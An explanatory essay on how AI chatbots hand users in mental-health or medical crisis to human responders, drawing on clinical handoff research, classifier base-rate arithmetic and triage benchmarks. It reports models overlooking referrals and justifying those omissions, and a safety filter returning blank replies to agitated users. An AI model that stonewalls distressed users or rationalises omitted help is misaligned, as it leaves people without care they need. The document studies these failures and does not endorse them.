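# AI escalation to human responders and the evidence from clinical handoffs

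## Clinical handoffs and the ways an AI system passes a user to a person

In medicine, a handoff is the transfer of responsibility for a patient, and information about them, from one party to another. Handoffs happen when a night doctor takes over a ward from a day doctor, a paramedic brings someone into an emergency department, or a family doctor refers a patient to a psychiatrist. AI chatbot companies now face a similar task, because some people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are suicidal, medically unwell or in danger from someone else, and need more help than software can give.

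An AI system escalates when it decides to involve a human in a user's case and does so. The responder is the human who should then help, whether a crisis counsellor, clinician, reviewer, relative or emergency worker. A referral does less than a handoff because it only points the person towards a service. In a cold referral, the sender gives the person a number, link or name and leaves them to make contact. In a warm handoff, the sender connects the person directly to the responder before leaving, as when a nurse walks a patient to the counsellor and introduces them.

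Both terms now appear in writing about AI. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, 2026) use "cold referral" for the stock hotline message that some chatbots produce. Saltz and Leibowicz (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026), in a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, ask whether a chatbot can make a warm handoff at all.

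### Why hospitals treat the handoff as a point of danger

A handoff usually transfers both information and responsibility, but it can transfer one without the other. A doctor going off shift may describe a patient fully without settling who will check the blood test, so both doctors know about the test but neither reads the result. Or the incoming doctor may take responsibility for the patient without hearing about an allergy.

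Reports of serious accidents drew attention to the risks of handoffs. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) describes handoffs as "high-risk transfer of care events". It reports that communication breakdown is the leading root cause of the sentinel events (roughly, unexpected deaths and serious injuries) that hospitals report to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. It also cites a large study of resident physicians at several hospitals, which found 24 medical errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions before the hospitals changed how doctors handed patients over. Neither finding isolates the effect of handoffs, because communication includes much more than shift changes and many ward errors have nothing to do with handoffs. Still, the concern was strong enough that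 the council accrediting American residency programmes required them to teach and assess handoffs.

Heilman and colleagues ran four focus groups at an academic emergency department with about 50,000 visits a year to ask whether I-PASS, a structured format for handoffs, would suit the work there. Participants liked its list of pending actions because it made clear what the listener was now responsible for, whether that was watching the patient, following up tests or starting from scratch. Staff also complained of constant interruptions, and one said that plans are easily mixed up when several patients are handed over at once. These are opinions from a single hospital, but they show that much can go wrong even when both parties are trained, in the same room and working from the same list.

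### How often the need arises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly active users have a conversation with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and some people fall into both groups. Using OpenAI's data, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) puts the number of people discussing suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT at more than a million a week.

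The 0.15% figure, which dates from October 2025, is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. The figure is based on what people typed, without a clinician examining them, so it will include some false alarms and miss users who hide their intent. Even if the true share were half as large, it would represent far more people than any hospital hands over. This probably partly explains why companies have favoured routes that need no staff.

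### Six routes from an AI system to a human

The routes differ in who has to act, what reaches the responder, and who is responsible afterwards. "Responsible" here refers to the person who must take the next step, not to legal liability.

| Route | Who acts | What reaches the responder | Who then holds responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis number on the screen | The user, who must call or text | Nothing until the user makes contact | The user |
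| Link that opens a call or chat | The user, with a tap | A new call or chat, without the earlier conversation | The user until a counsellor answers, then the crisis service while contact lasts |
| Review by company staff | Detection software, then a reviewer | The flagged conversation and its context | The company, for deciding what to do next; nobody has taken on the user's care |
| Alert to a chosen contact or parent | The company | A short notice without a transcript | Unclear: the contact has a request to check in, and no professional duty |
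| Takeover by a clinician | A clinician who joins or replaces the chatbot | Potentially the whole conversation | The clinician, under a duty of care |
| Contact with emergency services | The user, a relative or company staff | Whatever the caller knows, ideally including a location | The emergency service, once it takes the case |

Most of the published practice falls in the first two rows. In August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to 988 (the American crisis line), to Samaritans in Britain, and to an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI has since added local helplines that users can message with one click, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. The listings come from ThroughLine, a firm that specialises in online crisis support. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of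 our users* describes a similar system for Claude. A classifier, which is a small AI model, scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, a banner offers a helpline call, a chat with a trained professional or local services. A link saves the user from dialling, but it is still a cold referral because the user must decide to make contact.

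Whether a cold referral is a safe default is in dispute. Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some developers choose it to limit their own liability, and that it can backfire. In their hypothetical example, a teenager who mentions distress for the first time might take a stock helpline message as a brush-off and be slower to seek help again. The article is an argument rather than a trial, and several of its authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot. Kaveladze and colleagues concede that a chatbot which refuses to engage protects users from unreliable guidance and deliberate misuse. Saltz and Leibowicz reach a milder conclusion on clinical grounds, that ending the conversation and displaying a crisis number is not necessarily adequate support.

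Staff review brings in a human whom the user may never meet. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for threats of violence. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including any pattern over time. They may dismiss the case, send it for closer investigation or ban the user. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. A ban does not help someone who is suicidal, and in self-harm cases the reviewers decide whether to send an alert. Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns from user reports or third parties, which include assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is.

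Takeover by a clinician is most like a hospital handoff, because the receiver has professional obligations. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when and how they must act. Takeover requires clinicians on call, which a general-purpose chatbot does not ordinarily have. In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, and said this would take time.

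### What the laboratories did in early 2026, and what has changed

Saltz and Leibowicz compared six developers' public policies as of February 2026, ahead of a Partnership on AI workshop that OpenAI hosted in March. Most of the developers offered crisis resources, but they differed over whether the chatbot should keep talking to the user. OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy and suggest grounding exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to their surroundings. Google's guidelines for Gemini had it redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta supplied optional safety tools for outside developers. xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, though reportedly not every time. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy from DeepSeek on responding to suicidal users.

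To the two authors' knowledge, no company at the time escalated self-harm cases to the police or to direct human support. "Direct human support" should be read narrowly here, as bringing a counsellor or clinician to the user, because OpenAI had introduced alerts the previous autumn that could tell parents about a teenager at risk. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a process in which software detects a serious concern, trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress, and a linked parent receives a notice without access to the conversation. Participants in the March workshop called the warm handoff a core design problem that remained largely unsolved.

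In April 2026, Google announced a "one-touch" panel in Gemini from which a user can call, text or chat with a crisis line or visit its website (Jones Bell and Richardson, *An update on our mental health work*, 2026). The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation. Google also promised $30 million over three years to crisis lines around the world, which matters because a better link is of little use if nobody can answer. In May, OpenAI extended alerts to adults who nominate a friend or relative in advance (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Google's change makes a referral easier to take up, but neither company's change puts a trained responder in touch with a user who does not make contact.

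OpenAI's published position on involving the police has changed less. In 2025 it declined to refer self-harm cases to them, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described a possible exception for teenagers. The company was working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. In its April 2026 account of police referrals, OpenAI described them only for harm to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help themselves.

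Even the simplest route, referring users to resources, is unreliable. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to make these referrals.

### Three differences from a hospital

In a hospital handoff, the clinician handing over the patient passes on the relevant information. When a chatbot shows a crisis number, the user has to do this themselves, at the moment when they are least able to give an orderly account. They may also leave things out on purpose. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that some avoid helplines for the same reason. A person who told a chatbot about a suicide plan can tell a counsellor ten minutes later that they are just feeling low, and the counsellor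 has no way of knowing otherwise. The Partnership on AI counts handoffs to real-world care among the main challenges for chatbots, especially when the user does not want one.

A chatbot and a crisis line also share no record. In the department that Heilman and colleagues studied, staff wrote their handoff notes into the electronic medical record, where the next team could check what it had heard. By contrast, OpenAI does not monitor or take part in helpline conversations, and counsellors cannot access OpenAI accounts, according to eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora*. There are good privacy reasons for this separation, and some people would not call without it. But it means the counsellor cannot see weeks of conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot, in turn, usually has no access to the user's medical history, including any record of past self-harm and suicide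 attempts, which are the strongest predictors of later suicide.

Finally, the responder may never have agreed to receive anyone. An incoming emergency team is on the rota, expects patients and is present when the senior resident leads the handoff. If a chatbot suggests that a user text their sister, she has not agreed to help, and she may be asleep, estranged or part of the problem. Trusted Contact is a partial exception, because the nominated person must accept an invitation before the feature becomes active. Crisis lines agree to take callers in general, but no counsellor is expecting this particular caller, and nobody there will notice if the call never comes.

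## Deciding when to hand over

Each of these routes begins with a judgement that a user needs a human responder now. This is hard to judge because most people who mention death, chest pain or a violent partner are not in an emergency, and some people in an emergency don't mention anything like this. How sure a system should be before it escalates depends on how much harm a mistaken escalation does and how likely a correct one is to lead to help.

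### From a message to an action

Sometimes one message is enough to justify a handover. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from indirect ones, such as a remark about being a burden or feeling cut off from other people. Other signs become clear only over the course of a conversation. A user might mention losing a job, write an hour later that friends have stopped calling, and then ask an ordinary question about a medicine. Recent stress, isolation and access to lethal means are risk factors, but none of the three messages would stand out alone. Risk can also rise and fall within one conversation, so an estimate from the first message soon goes out of date.

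Either a separate classifier or the chatbot itself can use these signs to decide when to hand over. A classifier gives the text a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it raises a flag. A chatbot decides while composing its reply, and it can use context that a classifier may lack, such as that the user is a novelist or a nurse. But the chatbot's cut-off results from training and isn't set directly, so the developer has to run tests to find it.

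In 2017, the peer-support app Koko used software and human moderators to identify crises in users' short posts about stressful situations, as Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock describe in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. Classifiers labelled each post "crisis" or "not crisis" in 44 milliseconds on average. If the software was more than 95% confident of a crisis, the app acted without human review. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post independently, and their verdicts came back in a little over a minute.

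Koko then sent users an automated message asking them to pick the issue that troubled them most, with the option to reply that they were not in crisis. Those who chose suicide or self-injury got further questions about suicidal thoughts, past attempts and current plans, adapted from the protocols of the American suicide lifeline. Crisis lines teach the public a similar routine called "question, persuade, refer". Asking takes little effort and can bring out facts that no classifier could infer from the text, such as an attempt five years ago.

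Of the 1,580 Koko users whom the system flagged, 34.5% denied being in crisis. About half of these said the software had made a mistake, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who said it was a mistake and later answered a follow-up survey, 40.7% reported using a crisis service. This figure is rough because fewer than half of all flagged users answered the survey, but it suggests that a denial should lower the estimate of risk without ruling out a crisis.

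The next step is to assign a risk tier. Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them shared terms for severity, from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts of suicide, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. Koko used a much cruder rule. It classed users as "high-risk" if they reported any past attempt, current plan or significant suicidal thinking, then stopped asking questions and showed them the crisis resources. Other schemes define tiers by how soon the person needs help: routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within a day or two, or help immediately. These tiers are more useful to a chatbot because they already specify what to advise the user.

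Risk tiers matter only if they lead to different actions. A chatbot could keep talking and ask again later, suggest a doctor's appointment this week, offer to connect the user with a counsellor now, or urge the user to call an ambulance. If a product can only show or not show a helpline banner, it has two tiers in practice, however many risk levels its classifier assigns.

### Why a good classifier raises so many false alarms

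Three measures describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct. Unlike the other two, positive predictive value depends heavily on how common true cases are.

Jaroszewski and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.98 for Koko's classifier. Suppose a company applied it to a million users of a general-purpose chatbot, and 0.15% of them were true cases, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate.

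| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 960 | 19,970 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 540 | 978,530 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in fifty of the people who are not in crisis, but there are so many of them that most flags are false. Only 960 of the 20,930 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 4.6%. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from one week's users takes about 3,500 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 90 people. ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many weekly users, so OpenAI would need tens of thousands of reviewers to do the same.

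On its own test sample, the same classifier had a positive predictive value of 0.90. The published figures imply that between 15% and 22% of the posts in that sample were crisis posts; the range is probably due to rounding. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds of a true case by 32, which is its sensitivity (0.64) divided by its false positive rate (0.02). If 22% of posts are true cases, the odds start at about 0.28 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If 0.15% of a general-purpose chatbot's users are true cases, the odds start at 1 to 666 and rise to about 1 to 21, or about 5%. The flag is equally strong evidence in both settings, but far fewer of the chatbot's users are in crisis to begin with.

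Koko may have had some of this problem too. Its researchers expected about 9.5% of flagged users to be false alarms, a figure taken from the test sample, but the live system flagged only 5.4% of users who posted. If the published sensitivity and specificity held in live use, and each user counted as one post, about a third of the flags would have been false. This is only a rough check, because the moderators presumably removed some of those, but 9.5% looks too low.

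For rare conditions, specificity matters most. In the illustration, perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only to 7% if specificity stayed the same, whereas raising specificity to 0.999 would bring it to 49% with the original sensitivity. Today's language models should do better than a 2017 classifier, but even at a specificity of 0.999, about half the flags would be wrong.

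Human review adds a second filter. Suppose, again as an illustration, that reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and clear 95% of the false alarms. About 860 true cases and 1,000 false alarms remain, and the positive predictive value rises to 46%. Reviewers spend 3,500 hours reading, and the number of people missed rises from about 540 to 640 because reviewers mistakenly dismiss some true cases. They also can't recover anyone the software failed to flag, since they never see those conversations. But a company with reviewers can set the software's cut-off lower to catch more true cases, and rely on the reviewers to clear most of the added false alarms.

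Review also takes time, which a person in crisis may not have. It makes sense to show a helpline as soon as the software raises a flag, and to keep human review for decisions to contact someone other than the user.

### Where to set the threshold

The system should escalate once the probability that a user needs a person reaches some threshold, *p*. Let *h* be the harm of an unneeded escalation, such as embarrassment, lost trust, a counsellor's wasted time or a police visit. Let *b* be the benefit of a needed escalation that reaches a responder, and *q* the chance that a needed escalation reaches one.

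If the system escalates, the expected benefit is *p* × *q* × *b* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *h*. Escalation is worthwhile when the benefit is greater:

*pqb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to *p* > *h* / (*h* + *qb*).

If the benefit is 20 times the harm and every handoff reaches a responder, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If only a quarter reach one, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 16.7%. Koko's classifier, at 4.6%, falls just short of the lower threshold, so a company that automatically escalated all 20,930 flagged users in the illustration would do slightly more harm than good even if every handoff reached a responder. After the human review described above, the remaining flags would be well above both thresholds.

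The threshold also depends on the action. Nobody has measured the ratio of benefit to harm for any of the routes, so the ratios in the table below are only examples. A helpline banner might belong near the top and an unrequested police visit near the bottom.

| Benefit of a needed escalation, compared with the harm of an unneeded one | Threshold if every handoff succeeds | Threshold if one in four succeeds |
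|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 times | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The best argument for having several tiers of response is that the same user can be well above the threshold for a gentle question and the offer of a phone number, but well below the threshold for alerting a parent. A single cut-off for every action will be too high for the mild ones or too low for the drastic ones.

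When *q* is low, meaning that handoffs usually fail, the threshold rises and fewer escalations are justified, because a needed escalation seldom helps but an unneeded one still does its full harm. This could become an excuse for doing little, so it is better to repair the handoff, which lowers the threshold and justifies earlier escalation.

The formula rests on several assumptions. It assumes that a needed escalation has no effect if it fails, although Kaveladze and colleagues argue that a clumsy referral can put someone off seeking help. If a failed referral does as much harm as an unneeded one, the 16.7% threshold rises to 19%. The formula also uses the same *b* and *h* for every user, although a person with a history of forced hospitalisation could be harmed more by an unneeded escalation. It leaves out queues, although 20,000 unneeded calls would delay callers who need help. Finally,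 it assumes the system must either escalate or do nothing, when it could ask another question before deciding.

The formula also needs a reliable estimate of *p*, and asking the model for one does not work well. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026), chatbots rated their confidence in each triage decision. They rated it "high" 95.6% of the time, including for every emergency they underestimated. A developer would instead have to estimate *p* by checking how often cases with a given score turn out to be real.

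### How well current models make the decision

Weilnhammer and colleagues directly tested how well chatbots judge urgency. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with a language model's help, gave each chatbot a message containing every relevant fact, and asked it to choose between routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In their explanations, they often wrote that the person had declined severely but was not suicidal or violent.

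Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency. The chatbots did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, getting only 19.6% right and overstating the urgency of the rest. Clinicians agreed with one another less about intermediate levels of urgency, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But accuracy was still lowest for the within-a-week cases when the researchers counted only cases on which at least three-quarters of clinicians agreed.

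Most of the chatbots ranked the cases in roughly the right order but set different thresholds between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of more of the other cases, as one would expect if the chatbots differed mainly in their thresholds. The researchers then developed a fixed rule for correcting each chatbot's answers and tested it on new messages about the same cases. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. Several members of the team work for Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant. The chatbots tested are at least a generation behind current ones, although newer versions in the test were not consistently better than older ones at catching emergencies.

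A model can recognise a crisis and still fail to refer the user to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the research from the data company Scale AI that Nix reported in October, ran 25 models through 718 simulated conversations and scored their replies against criteria that clinicians had revised for each case. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis and 70.3% of those for directing the user to help. When a model met every recognition criterion, it still missed at least one referral criterion 35.3% of the time. This figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

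Most of these failures were less serious than the headline figure suggests. In a sample of 200, 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The advice was usually incomplete or generic, such as a general number where the clinician wanted a particular service. The other 5.5% offered no route, which is a serious failure when the model has clearly detected that the user is in crisis.

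Rein and colleagues also found that models did no better as the danger became more immediate. The average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting. One commercial model's safety filter apparently reacted more to heated language than to danger. The model returned a blank reply in 34.2% of conversations in which a user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

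To test whether the models could have done better, the researchers also showed each model one of its own inadequate replies beside a reply that met the missing criterion. When given the criterion, the models could usually pick the reply that met it. Without it, they mostly chose their own, and in 39.4% of their explanations about missing referrals they justified the omission. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from models and clinicians applying different standards for when to refer. The clinicians may not always be right, but for now users get replies based on the model's standard.

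Earlier work had already found problems at intermediate levels of risk. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, at five levels of risk, 100 times each. According to HealthDay, none of the three directly answered any very high-risk question, but they did not distinguish meaningfully between the intermediate levels. The study measured whether a chatbot answered, which is different from whether it referred the user to someone. A small pilot by Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026), *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, is more encouraging. Across 60 cases at three risk levels, Gemini 2.5 Flash escalated more as the risk rose.

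Long conversations appear to make the judgement harder. The company Mpathic tested six leading models in 300 role plays that 50 clinicians had designed, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study comparing models with clinicians, found that the course of a conversation weakened the models' detection. Rein and colleagues also recorded lower scores in conversations of several turns (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%), but could not establish why. The longer conversations may have been harder cases.

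Waiting to see how a conversation develops is harder to justify if models become less reliable as it goes on. This can happen even though a longer conversation should provide more information, and a human listener would normally grow surer with time. In that case, a developer needs a check that does not depend on the chatbot's ongoing assessment, such as a separate classifier that rereads the whole conversation at intervals.

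### Medical emergencies

Chatbots also advise people with physical symptoms. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that advises users on how urgently to see a clinician. The best-known result on such advice comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the product on 60 written cases in 16 variations each. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to an emergency department. It also overstated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

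That 51.6% comes from only four cases, covering two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It did well with obvious emergencies and badly with those where the danger was that the illness would get worse. In one asthma case, its response noted an early sign of failing breathing but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

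In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the exam-like format, which required a single letter and forbade follow-up questions, contributed to the measured failures. In one experiment on an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. However, when they repeated the test with the original cases and six models, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17% of responses with the original prompt and in 50% with free text. All the free-text responses scored as underestimates advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scorers had to classify as "24 to 48 hours". Many free-text answers also asked the patient to check something before deciding, as a nurse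 on a telephone line would.

So the 51.6% should not be treated as a general failure rate for chatbots, and perhaps not even for ChatGPT Health. The replication does not affect another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, which matters more for escalation. The product's crisis banner, which links to the 988 line, appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. When a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared every time. When the same message also included normal blood test results, it never appeared. Blood tests have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line, so a banner that disappears when normal results are added is not tracking risk.

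Other medical tests differ on whether chatbots tend to understate or overstate urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Across all cases, each overestimated it less than 8% of the time. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports a similar pattern for older people with depression. Three chatbots underestimated the urgency in 10% to 22% of responses, and gave a complete crisis response in at most 40% of the cases that needed one. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, used the ChatGPT Health cases to test a tool for physicians and found that it tended to overestimate urgency instead. A developer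 cannot assume that a chatbot is cautious in general, because it may send too many people with anxiety to a psychiatrist and too few with breathing problems to hospital.

### Early escalation and over-referral

The case for escalating early starts with an argument by Ramaswamy and colleagues that the risks are unequal, because a missed emergency can be fatal while an unnecessary referral mainly adds to the demand for care. Users can also leave the conversation at any moment, so a system that waits for certainty may lose its chance to hand over. And if models judge long conversations poorly, the extra turns may do little to improve the decision.

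In mental health, though, over-referral can harm people as well as waste appointments. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that active rescue, in which emergency services go to a person at imminent risk with or without consent, can be dangerous, particularly for minority groups who face more violence from the police. People whom clinicians label "high-risk" after the acute distress has passed may suffer in the institutions meant to protect them. Even a banner does harm if it appears whenever someone is sad, because users learn to ignore it or to avoid the words that trigger it, which makes risk harder to detect later.

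A developer should therefore count an unneeded escalation as an error and report it alongside missed emergencies. A system that refers everyone catches every emergency, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues' recalibration suggests that developers can reduce some over-referral without missing more emergencies. Where a trade-off remains, the choice depends on values as well as accuracy, and the people the police would visit should have a say in it.

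Better prediction will be of limited help in deciding when to hand over. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* describes a study at 12 Boston-area hospitals that followed 89,957 patients after clinicians had assessed their suicide risk. It reports that statistical models using all 87 items from the assessment predicted emergency visits for a suicide attempt within 90 days with an AUC of 0.87 for outpatients and 0.76 in emergency departments. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who went on to attempt suicide above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Those are respectable scores, but Koko's classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on its own task and would still be wrong about 95% of the people it flagged in the illustration. The Boston patients were also already with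 a clinician, whose full assessment the models could use. The researchers propose showing the result to that clinician straight after the assessment, according to MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk*.

Death by suicide is even harder to predict than an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. So *p* in the formula has to mean the probability that the person would be better off talking to a human now. If it meant the probability of death, almost nobody would pass the threshold for anything beyond a helpline number. The broader probability is also easier to estimate, and a chatbot can often improve its estimate by asking the user directly, then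 asking again later in the conversation if the answer is no.

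## What information must reach the responder

When an AI system escalates to a person, that person needs to know what is wrong and what to do next. Hospitals have studied what a sender should pass on, testing the I-PASS format far more than any other. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes 13 studies of handoff formats, ten of them on I-PASS.

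### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a mnemonic for the parts of a handoff, in the order the sender gives them. Illness severity comes first so that the receiver knows how worried to be before hearing any detail. Hospitals often use three levels: stable, unstable, and "watcher" for someone who could get worse. The patient summary covers the reason for admission, what has happened since, the sender's current assessment and the plan. The action list then gives the tasks the receiver is taking on.

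The fourth part, situation awareness and contingency planning, covers what might go wrong and what the receiver should do if it does. A good contingency plan has an if/then form, such as "if his temperature goes above 38.5, take blood cultures". In the last part, synthesis by the receiver (or read-back), the receiver repeats the main points in their own words and asks questions, and the sender corrects any mistakes. Read-back is the only part that the sender cannot complete alone, and the only one that shows whether the receiver understood the message.

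One scoring rule from the I-PASS trials is especially useful for software. A sender with no tasks to pass on had to write "nothing to do", and one who foresaw no problems had to say so. Otherwise the receiver could not tell whether a blank meant that there was nothing to report or that the sender had forgotten.

SBAR, the main alternative to I-PASS, has four parts: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It suits a nurse phoning a doctor about a patient who has suddenly got worse, because it ends with what the caller wants done. The basic version has no separate step for contingency plans or read-back. AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS makes patients safer as moderate and the evidence for SBAR as low. In one of the reviews AHRQ relies on, a third of the SBAR studies found no benefit.

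A chatbot's escalation is closer to that phone call than to a change of shift. AHRQ distinguishes handoffs within a hospital unit, which happen because a shift ends, from handoffs between units, which happen because the patient needs a different kind of care from a new team. Its review covers only the first kind, where both sides know the ward and the patient stays in the same bed. A user who moves from a chatbot to a counsellor gets both a new team and a different kind of care, so most of the I-PASS evidence comes from an easier setting.

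### What happened when hospitals adopted it

The best-known test took place in nine paediatric residency programmes in the United States and Canada. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses reviewed every record on the wards five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors classified each suspected incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change.

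| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (injuries due to errors) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. Handoffs took about as long as before, with doctors spending 2.4 minutes talking about each patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after it. Unpreventable events hardly changed, which is some reassurance that the nurses had not become less thorough. But medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, did not fall significantly.

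The study had no control group, so something else that changed in those hospitals could explain part of the improvement. Besides the mnemonic, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module, trained senior doctors to observe handoffs and give feedback, and put up posters on the wards. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these elements mattered most.

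Results also varied between hospitals. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors did not change significantly at three of them, so better handoffs do not guarantee fewer errors. At one hospital, errors fell by 45%, from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction shrinks from 23% to about 17%, which is still worthwhile.

A later project took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and to adult wards as well as children's. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of spoken handoffs that usually or always had all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. The share with a very good or excellent read-back rose from 31% to 83%. The harms from poor handoffs that resident doctors reported fell by about half, from 1.7 to 0.9 major harms and from 17.5 to 9.3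 minor harms per doctor per year.

These figures are weaker evidence than the 2014 counts because they come from the doctors' own reports. The doctors knew their hospital had adopted I-PASS, and only 58.6% of the surveys came back. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found better handoffs but no measurable benefit to patients. The researchers built a version of I-PASS into the electronic records of two trauma centres and introduced it by email. They examined 705 written handoffs, from before the change to 18 months after it, and eight of the nine items they scored improved. But the rates of readmission, urinary infection, blood clots,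 wound infection and delirium did not differ significantly between 1,012 patients admitted before the change and 972 admitted after it.

The study may have been too small to detect a benefit, and a urinary infection has many causes besides a poor handoff. Stenquist and colleagues also suggest that their programme was not thorough enough. They scored whether each item was present but not whether it was accurate, and read-back was not among the nine items. A company that builds a template into its chatbot would be copying this programme more closely than the one in the nine children's hospitals.

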